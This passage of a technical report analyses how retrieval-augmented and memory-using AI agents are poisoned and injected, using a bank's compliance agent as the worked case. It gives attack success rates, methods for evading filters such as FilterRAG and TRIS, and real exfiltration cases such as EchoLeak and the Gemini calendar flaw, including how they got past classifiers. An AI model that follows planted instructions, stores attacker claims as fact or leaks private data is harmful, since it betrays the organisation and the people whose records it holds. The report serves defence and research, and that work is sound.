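- **A recursive language model** receives every passage from every Wikipedia article that appears in the top 100 results, typically about 2,600 passages. The model writes code to search and compare them, and calls itself on smaller parts.

Korn ran each system under three conditions: with a clean knowledge base, with one plainly written false passage per question, and with one CorruptRAG text per question. The two planted texts for each question argued for the same false answer. An attack counted as successful only if the system gave the false answer and not the correct one.

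The next table covers only questions that each system answered correctly when the knowledge base was clean. The column for the plain passage also excludes questions for which the search did not retrieve that passage.

| Design | Correct with a clean knowledge base | CorruptRAG succeeds | Plain false passage succeeds, once found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 44.7% |
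| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Recursive language model | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% |

Letting the model search repeatedly roughly halved CorruptRAG's success. Korn attributes this to the agent's ability to look for other sources and side with the majority. The median answer time rose only from 6.4 to 11 seconds. The recursive model resisted best but took 79.5 seconds.

When the agent gave a wrong answer, it often repeated the attack's reasoning. 63 percent of its wrong answers used phrases typical of the planted text, such as "outdated" or "latest data", compared with 34 percent for plain RAG. A compliance officer would see a false answer with a plausible reason for it. The agent gave the right answer and pointed out the conflict in only about 7 to 8 percent of cases, after correction for the grading model's errors.

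### Separating ranking from persuasion

CorruptRAG may be more effective than a plain false passage because the search retrieves it more often or because the model is more likely to accept it. In the three non-recursive designs, the search returned the plain passage for about 61.5 percent of questions and the CorruptRAG text for nearly all of them.

To separate the two effects, Korn took the questions for which the search had returned both versions, each in its own run. Ranking cannot explain a difference on these questions, because the model saw the planted text either way. If $B$ is this set of questions and $A$ is the attack success rate, then

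$$\text{persuasion} = A_{\text{CorruptRAG}}(B) - A_{\text{plain}}(B)$$

For plain RAG, CorruptRAG succeeded on 83.0 percent of all 921 questions and the plain passage on 32.8 percent. Korn attributed 32.2 points of this 50.2-point gap to persuasion and the other 18.0 to ranking.

| Design | Total gap, in points | Persuasion | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 50.2 | 32.2 | 18.0 |
| Agentic RAG | 34.5 | 30.2 | 4.3 |
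| Debate | 17.7 | −1.8 | 19.5 |
| Recursive language model | 8.4 | 8.2 | 0.2 |

For the agent, nearly the whole gap came from how often a retrieved passage changed its answer. The plain passage seldom did so even when the search found it, so finding it more often would have made little difference. In the debate system, CorruptRAG's wording had no measurable effect, possibly because the copies of the model dropped it as they restated their passages to each other. But the debate system still adopted the claims in about half of the false passages it received, regardless of wording.

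The ranking figure is what remains after subtracting the effect of persuasion, so it could also reflect other differences between the questions. Korn describes the split as an observation and doesn't claim that removing one effect would prevent that share of the attacks.

### How far these results apply to the bank

The debate result is the least reliable because that system gave no definite answer to 41.4 percent of questions even with a clean knowledge base, far worse than its inventors reported. Korn used a different model than the inventors did and followed their published code, which differs from their paper.

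The recursive model's advantage may come from reasoning better about conflicting passages, or the planted text may have less influence as one passage in 2,600 than as one in ten. Korn could not separate these explanations because most of the larger collections were too long for GPT-5-mini to read at once.

Korn's question counts are also slightly inconsistent. The paper starts with about 1,070 questions and removes 229, which would leave about 841, not 921. This shouldn't affect the comparison, since all four systems answered the same questions.

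Several differences suggest that the bank would do worse than these figures indicate. GPT-5-mini probably learned many of the Wikipedia answers in training, so it could sometimes ignore a false passage and answer from memory, but no model has memorised who approved a payment to Tarn Freight. Wikipedia also tends to repeat a fact in several places, while the bank may have only one record of a payment, leaving the agent no other records to outweigh a false one. Questions with short factual answers were the most vulnerable in all four designs, and "employee 114" is such an answer. Korn's attacker also didn't try to exploit the weaknesses of a particular design.

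On the other hand, GPT-5-mini is small and no longer recent. Korn cites an earlier benchmark in which systems built on Claude models resisted poisoning much better than others. The ranking of the designs is probably more useful to the bank than the exact percentages.

### When the agent remembers the falsehood

Long-term memory can turn one bad document into a lasting problem. Suppose a letter from Tarn Freight, a supplier, claims that the bank exempted the company from conflict checks in March. The agent reads the letter while processing an invoice and saves the note "Tarn Freight is exempt from conflict checks," without recording that the claim came from the supplier. In June, the agent looks into a different payment, finds its own note and skips the check.

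The best-known early attack on agent memory is AgentPoison, from 2024. The attacker plants records that the search returns only when a request contains a chosen trigger phrase, so the agent otherwise behaves normally. Few outsiders would have the access this attack requires. According to *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), it assumes that the attacker has full access to the inner workings of both the retriever and the language model.

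Attacks from 2026 need much less access, because the agent writes the bad entry itself. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into writing, retrieval and use. The agent has to save the attacker's meaning, but not necessarily the exact words. A later search has to return the entry, and the entry has to change what the agent answers or does.

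In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents and web pages to make assistants save invented facts about their users. GPT-5.5 saved them in up to 99.8 percent of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95 percent. When an assistant retrieved one of these entries in a later conversation, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 percent of tests, depending on the model.

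*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single planted text through five open-source memory systems. The text was an instruction presented as something to remember rather than a false fact, but it has to pass through the same three steps. An agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna worked through 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks, such as office work, banking and travel booking. The planted text appeared once, during the first task, and the attacker did nothing more.

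The table shows how far it got. For the last column, another language model had rewritten the text repeatedly to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Saved to memory | Later tasks that retrieved it | Sequences with at least one later task affected | The same, with rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
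| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |

The systems differ mainly in what they do with the text after reading it. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and this step often dropped the planted text. Graphiti stored the planted text almost every time, but it answers searches with short statements about how things are related, and these often left the text out. A-MEM searches notes on whole sessions and returned the planted text for 90 percent of later tasks. Once the agent had retrieved the text, it acted on it about 23 percent of the time with either A-MEM or Graphiti. The text therefore affected more tasks with A-MEM (21 percent) than with Graphiti (8 percent) only because A-MEM retrieved it more often.

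When the agent acted on the planted text, the memory system also saved a record of that action, creating another copy that looked like an established practice. With the rewritten text in A-MEM, the agent retrieved at least one such copy in 63 percent of the later tasks where it retrieved planted content. Deleting the original entry would not have removed these copies.

A memory full of ordinary entries gives some protection, because they compete with the planted text for places in the search results. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before planting the text, and used sequences that mixed different kinds of work. Letta had no affected tasks. With Memora, only 5 percent of later tasks were affected, but they were spread over 45 percent of the sequences. A bank that uses its agent for months would have a fuller memory than a new customer, but also many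 more later tasks in which a bad entry could surface.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of 50 percent across six types of memory attack. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that more readily wrote to and read from their memory. The study attributes this vulnerability to agents retrieving old entries without verifying where they came from.

### Vectors that attract most searches

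*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the black-hole attack, in which an attacker inserts vectors near the centre of the stored embeddings. These vectors turn up in the results of many unrelated searches, so the attacker doesn't need to know the user's question.

This works because of how distances behave when vectors have hundreds of entries. Suppose the stored vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are independent draws from one distribution. Let $c$ be their average and $V$ their total variance, which is the variance of each entry added up. Then the average squared distances are

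$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x_i - c\|^2 = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)V, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|x_i - x_j\|^2 = 2V$$

A typical vector is therefore about 1.4 times as far from another vector as from the centre. This hardly matters when vectors have few entries, because some happen to lie very close together, but such pairs become extremely rare when there are many independent entries. For 768 independent, normally distributed entries, even the nearest of a million vectors would typically be at a squared distance of about 1.55$V$, which is still further than the centre. Hardly any genuine vectors lie near the centre, so almost none would compete with a vector planted there.

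Real collections cover many subjects, and vectors planted at a single centre can't attract searches about all of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues therefore sort the collection's vectors into thousands of clusters and plant vectors at the centre of each. When the planted vectors equalled 1 percent of the collection, 46 to 94 percent of searches returned at least one in the top ten, depending on the collection and embedding model.

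That meets the retrieval condition but not necessarily the generation condition. When the researchers attached harmful text to the vectors and ran a full question-answering system, its score for word overlap with the correct answers fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on a harder dataset. The damage is serious but much less than a reader might expect from "94 percent of searches attacked".

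HotpotQA's collection has about 5.2 million passages, so the attacker would have to add roughly 52,000 vectors to reach one percent.

The attack can work with only part of the index, or none of it. When the attacker had a tenth of HotpotQA's vectors, planted items took 62 percent of the places in the top ten, compared with 77 percent when the attacker had all of them. An attacker with no access to the stored vectors can embed public question sets with the same embedding model and use the centres of the resulting vectors instead. Items planted this way took more than 30 percent of the places on 10 of 14 collections. On HotpotQA, this method worked better than full access, probably because people's questions resemble each other more than they resemble the documents.

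In every version of the attack, the attacker has to insert vectors directly. A supplier who sends the bank an invoice can't do this, because the bank's own encoder computes the embedding from the invoice's text. The realistic danger is a published dataset that comes with precomputed embeddings. Li, Zhou and colleagues poisoned three such datasets, and more than 93 percent of searches then returned a planted item. If the bank discards the supplied vectors and embeds the text itself, it removes the planted vectors, but any false text remains.

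### Who can write to the bank's knowledge base

In these experiments, the attacker can already add text. Lu and colleagues explicitly leave open whether real systems allow this. Korn's 82 percent is therefore the chance that an attack works once the document is in the collection, and does not measure how likely a company is to suffer one.

Zou and colleagues say that public wiki editors, website operators, and insiders could plant poisoned text. They cite an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents. That estimate is relevant to a system that searches the public web, but less relevant to one that searches a bank's private records, because different people write them.

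| Writer | What they can add | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier or customer | Invoices, letters and emails | They have to guess the question, and the document usually carries their name |
| Employee | Notes, shared files and internal wiki pages | Logins and edit histories |
| Data vendor | Thousands of records at once, perhaps with embeddings | Contracts and the bank's own checks |
| Host operator | Altered or outdated index files on the disk | Encryption, plus checks for tampering and old copies |
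| The agent itself | Notes in its long-term memory | Whatever the bank lets it save |

Without the key, the host operator can damage an encrypted index or replace it with an old copy, but can't insert a convincing false passage. The operator is therefore probably not the most dangerous source of poisoned documents, despite having the most control over the machine.

Employee 114 is much better placed to use CorruptRAG, which requires the attacker to know the question and the true answer. Employee 114 can easily guess that someone will ask who approved the payments to Tarn Freight. The payment system may not let employee 114 edit the payment record, but if the agent's index also covers shared folders, the employee can save a memo there that names a different approver. The search scores the memo and the official record in the same way, and both appear as text in the model's prompt.

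Tarn Freight could try something similar in a letter, though the bank would know who sent it. A stranger would first have to get a document into the bank's files, for example by sending a complaint that the bank must keep.

Researchers have paid much less attention to controlling who can add documents to the collection. Most of the attacks in Xu and colleagues' survey begin by planting content, but only four of the 56 defence papers it covers focus on protecting the collection.

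Most false passages in a company's files probably come from honest employees who left an old policy in a shared folder or typed the wrong number. Korn's plainly written passage is a reasonable stand-in for these mistakes. When the search returned it, plain RAG gave its false answer about half the time, and the agent did so about one time in seven.

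## Filtering, outvoting and tracing poisoned documents

Suppose employee 114 saves a false memo in a shared folder, saying that employee 131 approved the payment to Tarn Freight. The bank can keep the memo out of the index, remove it from the search results, let other passages outvote it, or trace a false answer back to it. These defences act at different times, so the bank can combine them.

Published results for these defences often come from easy tests. Many researchers use PoisonedRAG with five planted texts per question and an attacker who does not know about the defence. Employee 114, however, needs only one memo and may know which software the bank uses. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) calls the single-document setting "largely unexplored" in earlier work on defences. It therefore matters whether anyone has tested each defence against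 an informed attacker and against a single planted text.

### Before the bank stores a document

*DenialRAG* (2026) tests five defences, all of which act after the false document has entered the collection. The bank can act earlier by controlling who may write to each part of the knowledge base. For questions about payments, the agent could search only records exported from the payment system, which employee 114 cannot edit. The memo would go into a separate collection of informal documents. But the agent would then miss useful explanations in the shared folders when it answers these questions.

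Digital signatures help enforce this separation. The payment system signs each record it exports, and the program that builds the index rejects any record whose signature doesn't match. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the text is true. If Tarn Freight signs a letter claiming an exemption from conflict checks, the signature shows only that the claim came from Tarn Freight. A clerk can sign a record that contains the wrong employee number, and an old policy still has a valid signature after the bank replaces it.

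The index also has to keep the source of each passage after the documents are split. This source label should be stored outside the text, because employee 114 could type "official payment record" at the top of a memo. The retrieval program can then use the label to rank passages. Tran and colleagues describe a system called RAGRank that adds the authority of the source to the search score.

A version history records each change to a document, who made it and when. It can expose a common false claim, that the true answer is out of date, but it doesn't block false text. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG, the single-document attacks described earlier, both use this claim. If the memo says that the bank corrected the payment record in April, the record's history will show whether anyone did.

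An attacker who knows about these controls has to persuade an authorised person to enter the false text, or steal that person's login or signing key. This is harder than saving a memo, but one successful attempt is enough.

### Filtering the search results

The search method can remove some planted texts. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested an attack that plants two documents per question and optimises their wording to score well in a vector search. The attack succeeded 38 percent of the time against vector search alone, but never in 50 attempts when the system also scored passages by keyword. When the attacker optimised for both kinds of search, the attack succeeded 20 to 44 percent of the time. Combining the two would probably not stop employee 114, whose memo uses the same ordinary words as the question.

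Other filters examine the passages after the search. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from the observation that a planted text has to match the question and also push an answer. It therefore tends to repeat words from both. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each passage separately. It then looks in the passage for words that match the question or that answer, including words with similar meanings, and calculates

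$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{total appearances of matching words}}{\text{number of different words in the passage}}$$

FilterRAG removes passages with a density of 0.2 or more. The next table uses the question "Who approved the payment to Tarn Freight?" It excludes matches on small words such as "to" and counts "paid" as a match for "payment".

| Passage | Matching words | Different words | Density | Result |
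|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who approved the payment to Tarn Freight? Employee 131 approved the payment to Tarn Freight." | 10 | 9 | 1.11 | Removed |
| "£72,000 paid to Tarn Freight, approved by employee 114" | 6 | 9 | 0.67 | Removed |
| A page of policy on supplier payments | 15 | 150 | 0.10 | Kept |

The filter catches the planted text but also removes the true record, because a short factual record is as dense as an attack. Employee 114 could get past the filter by adding 45 unrelated words to the memo, which would reduce its density to 0.19. The extra words might lower the memo's rank in the search results.

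The filter did well in the published tests. Edemacu and colleagues used 100 questions from each of three standard collections. For each question they supplied two planted and two clean passages, and the filter passed up to two of the four to the model. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, the filter reduced the attack's success rate from 88 to 3 percent and raised correct answers from 11 to 76 percent. Without planted passages, the system got 83 percent right, so the filter's mistakes lowered accuracy by about seven points. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines the density with other measurements, such as how predictable the text is to a language model. It got 81 percent right.

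The results depend heavily on the threshold. These figures are for GPT-4 on MS MARCO:

| Density threshold | Planted share of the passages the model read | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 20% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28% |

A strict threshold removes too many legitimate passages, and a loose one lets poisoned ones through. The bank would need examples of real attacks on its own records to find the right threshold, and it probably has none. Edemacu and colleagues did not test the filter against an attacker who knew about it or an attack that used only one planted text.

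### The three layers of TRIS

Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three filters that look for different signs of an attack.

1. The first layer computes new embeddings for the retrieved passages with a different encoder, sorts them into three clusters and keeps only the largest cluster.
2. The second layer compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and removes passages that overlap too much. PoisonedRAG's simpler version puts a copy of the question at the start of each planted text, so this is a direct check for that attack.
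3. The third layer asks a language model to answer the question from memory. It removes a passage that strongly contradicts this answer, unless the passage gives evidence of a genuine update. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

In the recommended setting, the third layer runs only when the first two disagree. Munir and colleagues tested TRIS with GPT-3.5 on 100 questions per collection, with five planted texts per question and 50 retrieved passages.

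| Collection | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TRIS | Correct with no attack | Correct under attack, no defence | Correct under attack, TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 33% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 13% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 32% | 76% |

Most of this protection comes from spotting the copied question. On Natural Questions, the second layer alone cut the attack's success to 4 percent, compared with 33 percent for the first layer alone. An attacker who knows how TRIS works can reword the question. The search still found nearly all the reworded texts, and the attack succeeded 32 percent of the time against the first two layers, compared with 45 percent with no defence. Running the third layer on every question reduced this to 15 percent but added 16 to 19 seconds. Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who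 also know which encoder or thresholds TRIS uses.

The third layer can't help with the bank's private records, which no model has memorised. Munir and colleagues tested it on ten questions about events too recent for the model to know, and it removed nothing. Removing nothing is safer than guessing, but it leaves the bank with only the first two layers.

TRIS also discards many genuine passages. In the tests with reworded questions on Natural Questions, the first two layers removed about 17 of the 50 passages per question, of which only two or three were planted. They therefore discarded about a third of the genuine passages. The bank's agent could not answer a question about a payment if the filter removed the only record of it. On HotpotQA, where answers often depend on two passages, using all three layers on every question let the attack succeed 31 percent of the time, compared with 12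 percent for the first two layers alone.

TRIS's effectiveness also depends on the number of retrieved passages. With only five, the clusters were too small to be reliable, and the attack succeeded 85 to 93 percent of the time. With ten or more, it succeeded at most 4 percent of the time.

The attack with a single planted text failed even without a defence, apparently because one PoisonedRAG text among 50 passages had too little influence, so that test is not evidence of whether TRIS works. Employee 114's memo would look more like the cases that TRIS missed on HotpotQA. Most of those planted texts copied the style of a real Wikipedia article and changed only the name that mattered.

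Filters that look for unusual passages can fail when planted texts fill the results. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested a detector that looks for odd patterns in the search scores. With one planted passage among the five retrieved, it caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the false claim. With five planted passages, it caught none, probably because there were few or no honest passages left to compare with the planted ones.

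### Letting the passages vote

A planted text can influence how the model interprets the legitimate passages beside it. The CorruptRAG attack, for example, uses text that labels them outdated. RobustRAG prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as the first defence of this kind with a mathematical guarantee.

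Suppose the agent retrieves ten passages about the payment. Seven lead to the answer "employee 114", two lead to "employee 131", and one does not answer the question. In the worst case, each corrupted passage moves one vote from the right answer to the wrong one.

| Corrupted passages | Votes for employee 114 | Votes for employee 131 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | Correct |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | Correct |
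| 2 | 5 | 4 | Correct |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Wrong |

The right answer survives two corruptions but not three. In general, if the right answer has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, the right answer is safe against $c$ corrupted passages when

$$a - c > b + c$$

This holds whatever the attacker writes, because each passage gets only one vote, however persuasive it is. It holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system, including the defence, the model and the question.

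An attacker who can only add passages may do less damage, because new passages push out the lowest-ranked old ones, which may not have supported the right answer. If the three lowest-ranked passages were the two for employee 131 and the one with no answer, three planted memos would leave the vote at 7 to 3.

Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers rarely have identical wording. RobustRAG therefore counts keywords across the answers and has the model write the final answer from the common ones, much as the privacy system DP-KSA does but without adding noise. With the settings Xiang and colleagues used for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least two of ten answers. A single planted passage can't meet that threshold with a new keyword, but it can supply the second appearance of a keyword that is already in one other answer.

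To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues list every set of keywords that an attacker could cause to survive and check that the model answers correctly from each one. If there are too many sets, they count the question as unprotected. A second version combines the model's next-word predictions instead. Each passage can add at most 1 to any word's total probability, which again limits its influence.

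Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions per collection with ten passages from Google Search. With Mistral-7B on a set of questions about recent news, the keyword version of RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly without an attack, compared with 69 percent for ordinary RAG. For 38 percent of the questions, they could guarantee a right answer whatever an attacker wrote in one added passage. Against PoisonedRAG, it gave the false answer 15 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for ordinary RAG. The guaranteed figure is lower than the measured accuracy because it covers every text an attacker could write. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

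This defence is the best tested in this section on both counts, because its guarantee covers informed attackers and its main experiments use a single planted passage.

### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee requires useful honest passages to outnumber malicious ones. When half of the ten passages were malicious, Xiang and colleagues could not certify any answers. The bank's index may contain just one record of the payment. Then one passage votes for employee 114, the other honest passages give no answer, and employee 114's memo ties the vote at 1 to 1. A second memo would outvote the record. Voting protects facts that many independent documents repeat, such as a company's address, much better than facts recorded once.

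The number of planted passages also has to stay small, and RobustRAG cannot ensure this. If employee 114 can save 20 memos, they may fill the results. The bank would have to set its own limit, for example by allowing only one passage per author in each set of results.

Answering from each passage separately also works poorly for questions that need two facts. One passage shows that employee 114 approved the payment and another shows that employee 114 owns part of the supplier, but neither passage alone reveals the conflict. RobustRAG can put several passages in each group, making related facts more likely to stay together, but this leaves fewer groups to vote, and one planted passage can corrupt a whole group. An agent can partly avoid this by searching for each fact separately and voting on each result. However, the published guarantee covers only one answer from one set of passages, so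 an error in an early vote could still send the agent to the wrong record.

Later systems try to use the evidence better. *ReliabilityRAG* prioritises more reliable documents and keeps a provable guarantee under certain assumptions. For the bank, this could let documents from the payment system outrank those from a shared folder, if the source labels are correct. Tan, Zheng and colleagues propose another method with a provable guarantee in *PRA-RAG*, partly because existing defences are unreliable when the model knows little about the passages' subject. The bank's private records are an extreme example of this problem.

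### When a defence creates new errors

A defence can stop some attacks but make other answers wrong. Dahal and Xiong checked for this by comparing answers to the same questions with and without each defence. They tested keyword voting adapted from RobustRAG, and TrustRAG, which removes suspicious clusters of passages and then tries to resolve conflicts between the rest. They also tested a simple prompt warning that some evidence might be unreliable.

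With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed the false claim from 20 of 100 answers but added it to 20 others. It therefore had no net effect on the usual measure, which checks whether an answer contains the attacker's claim. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed answers and confirmed 16 of the 20 improvements. They also found that 14 of the 20 apparent failures mentioned the false claim only to question or reject it.

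They therefore had a language model judge whether each answer endorsed the claim. The next table shows the results for Natural Questions, again with one planted passage and 100 questions.

| Defence | Answers containing the false claim | Answers endorsing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Warning in the prompt | 70 | 55 |
| Keyword voting | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

Keyword voting looks slightly better in the first column, but TrustRAG is clearly better in the second. The second column is more useful to the bank because a compliance officer needs to know when a memo conflicts with the payment record. The judge was uncertain about some answers, so the rest can't all be counted as safe.

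The warning made results worse on both collections. On HotpotQA, endorsements rose from 35 to 61. These tests used Llama 3 8B, a small, old model, and a current model might respond better to a warning. The attacker also did not adapt to any of the defences. TrustRAG may work less well for the bank because it partly relies on comparing passages with what the model learned in training.

### Tracing a false answer to its source

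A compliance officer notices that the agent has wrongly named employee 131. If the bank saved the passages that the model read, it can find the cause by repeating the question without some of them. Dahal and Xiong do this in their experiments, removing the suspected passages, keeping the others in the same order, and retrieving no replacements. They also repeat the question with only the suspected passages.

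| Passages given to the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| All ten | Employee 131 |
| All except the memo | Employee 114 |
| Only the memo | Employee 131 |

This result would be strong evidence that the memo caused the false answer. With ten passages, removing each one in turn requires only ten extra answers, and the method works when there is a single planted text. It can miss the cause if two memos make the same claim, because removing either one leaves the other. The bank should therefore also remove similar passages together. Some false answers depend on both a planted passage and a genuine one, so removing the genuine passage would also correct the answer. Someone therefore still has to read any passage whose removal changes the answer to judge whether it was planted.

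Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look inside the model instead. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each token in a passage pushes the model towards giving an answer. For a token with embedding $x_i$, the influence is

$$\text{influence}(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \right\rVert_2$$

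where $y$ is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". A high value means that a small change to the token's embedding would greatly change the probability of that phrase.

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. It keeps those that recur in several passages. For example, if "131" is influential in four of five passages, it becomes a candidate. TRACE then measures which tokens push the model towards "131" and raises an alarm if the same ones recur across passages. The tokens it finds often include the attacker's chosen answer, so investigators know what to look for.

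Chen and colleagues designed TRACE to run before the model answers, but the bank could also run it afterwards on saved passages. They tested it against PoisonedRAG with five planted texts per question and five retrieved passages. In its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected over 90 percent of attacks on nearly all of the six models. In a balanced setting, averaged over three models, it detected 88 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on 13 percent of clean questions.

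That false alarm rate is too high to use TRACE on every question. If ten of 10,000 questions have poisoned results, TRACE would flag about nine of them along with about 1,300 clean ones. It also tends to flag clean passages that agree with each other. On 17 clean questions where at least three passages supported the right answer, it raised an alarm 39 percent of the time. It is more useful after someone reports a wrong answer, because the bank then has a reason to suspect the passages retrieved for that question.

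TRACE would not find employee 114's memo, however. It needs the same influential words to appear in several passages, and Chen and colleagues say they did not test it on isolated planted documents. They also do not establish what happens if an attacker words the false answer differently in each text. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, so the bank could use it with a model on its own server but usually not with one accessed through another company's service.

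RAGForensics, an earlier method, starts from a known false answer and asks a language model which retrieved texts support it. In Chen and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B, it detected slightly fewer attacks than TRACE and took about nine seconds per question, compared with just over one second for TRACE. The delay hardly matters in an investigation. Tran and colleagues list several other methods, including ContextCite, which identifies the parts of the prompt that an answer relied on.

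Once the bank has found the memo, the version history shows who saved it and when. The bank can remove the memo from the index and repeat the questions for which the search had returned it. It also has to check the agent's long-term memory for notes based on the memo. If each note lists its source documents, the bank can find and delete the notes that came from the memo. Otherwise someone has to search for the memo's claim in every wording the agent might have used.

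## Hidden instructions in retrieved text and data that leaves through tools

A false memo can make the bank's agent give a wrong answer, and an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice can make it send the bank's records to a stranger. The second attack is called indirect prompt injection.

### Why the model cannot separate orders from documents

Ordinary database software can keep commands and data apart. The programmer writes a command with an empty slot for the customer's text. The database never runs that text, even if it looks like a command.

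A language model has no such slot. The agent's software joins the bank's instructions $s$, the officer's question $q$ and the retrieved passages $d$ into one sequence of tokens. The model then computes the probability of each output token $y_t$ from that whole sequence and the output so far:

$$P(y_t \mid s,\ q,\ d,\ y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to obey some parts more than others. But the markers are tokens too, and training only makes a model less likely to obey $d$. The bank can't remove the influence of $d$ altogether, because the answer has to depend on the documents.

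Some documents also contain instructions that the agent should follow. If an officer asks the agent to "deal with the requests in my inbox", it has to act on what other people wrote. The agent often can't tell from the wording alone whether a request is legitimate, because that depends on who sent it and what the officer intended.

### Three conditions for theft

The bank's agent has all three parts of what Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination that makes theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out.

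| Condition | In the bank's case |
|---|---|
| Reads untrusted content | The agent retrieves invoices and letters that suppliers wrote |
| Can reach private data | It searches staff and transaction records |
| Can send something out | It writes to people outside the bank |

Suppose an invoice from Tarn Freight contains an instruction to reply with everything the bank holds on employee 114. When a compliance officer asks about recent payments, the agent retrieves the invoice, finds the complaint letter and the register of interests, and emails both to Tarn Freight.

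Protected hardware does not prevent this, even if it has no flaws and every attestation check passes. The key broker releases the index key because the approved software requests it, and the GPU returns the model's request to send the email unchanged. TLS then encrypts the stolen letter on its way out, so the cloud provider can't detect the theft by inspecting the traffic.

Removing any one of the three conditions would prevent this, but each is also part of the agent's job.

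### What researchers have demonstrated

Researchers have found this combination in several widely used assistants. The table covers four cases, one of which had two separate entry points.

| Case | Entry | Data within reach | Exit | Fix | Known criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | An email from anyone | Mail, files, chats | Image address, forwarded by a Teams service | Microsoft, by June 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
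| Google Gemini and Calendar (January 2026) | A calendar invitation | Private meetings | Description of a new calendar event | Google, by January 2026 | None reported |
| Atlassian Rovo, file route (August 2026) | A file the user uploads | Work tickets, internal pages, connected apps | Web address that Rovo opened | Unconfirmed on 8 August 2026 | None reported |
| Atlassian Rovo, link route (August 2026) | A link the user clicks | The same | Image address that Rovo fetched | Atlassian, 8 July 2026 | None reported |
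| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (December 2026) | An email | Mail, documents, financial information | Bing, generated files, code sandbox | Microsoft, September to November 2026 | None known to the discoverers |

**EchoLeak.** Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's mail, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Labs could steal that data by sending an employee one email, which the employee did not have to open.

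The researchers got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions by writing the email as if to its human recipient, with no mention of AI. To get Copilot to retrieve the email, they made it long and gave it sections on many common workplace subjects, so that the passages it was split into had embeddings close to those of many different questions. Unlike the black-hole attack on vector indexes, this attack needed no access to the index.

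Once Copilot had read the email, it put private information into the web address of an image. Browsers load images automatically, so the address and the information in it would reach the attacker's server without a click. Microsoft had Copilot remove outside links from its answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. Microsoft also limited the browser to images from approved domains, one of which hosted a Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The researchers could also stop Copilot from naming the email among its sources.

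Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Willison noted on 11 June that the fix was in place. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak as evidence that threats to agents are "operational rather than hypothetical". It worked on a real product, but it shows only what criminals could have done.

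Miggo Security showed that data can leave through a calendar event as well as through a web address. According to The Hacker News, the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Gemini, Google's assistant, reads the invitation only when the victim asks about their schedule, such as whether they have meetings on Tuesday. It then writes a summary of the victim's private meetings into a new calendar event and gives the victim a harmless reply. In many companies' settings, the attacker could see the new event.

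Google already ran a separate model to detect malicious prompts. It missed this one because the instructions looked harmless, according to Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026). Users often ask to create an event or summarise a day's meetings. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.
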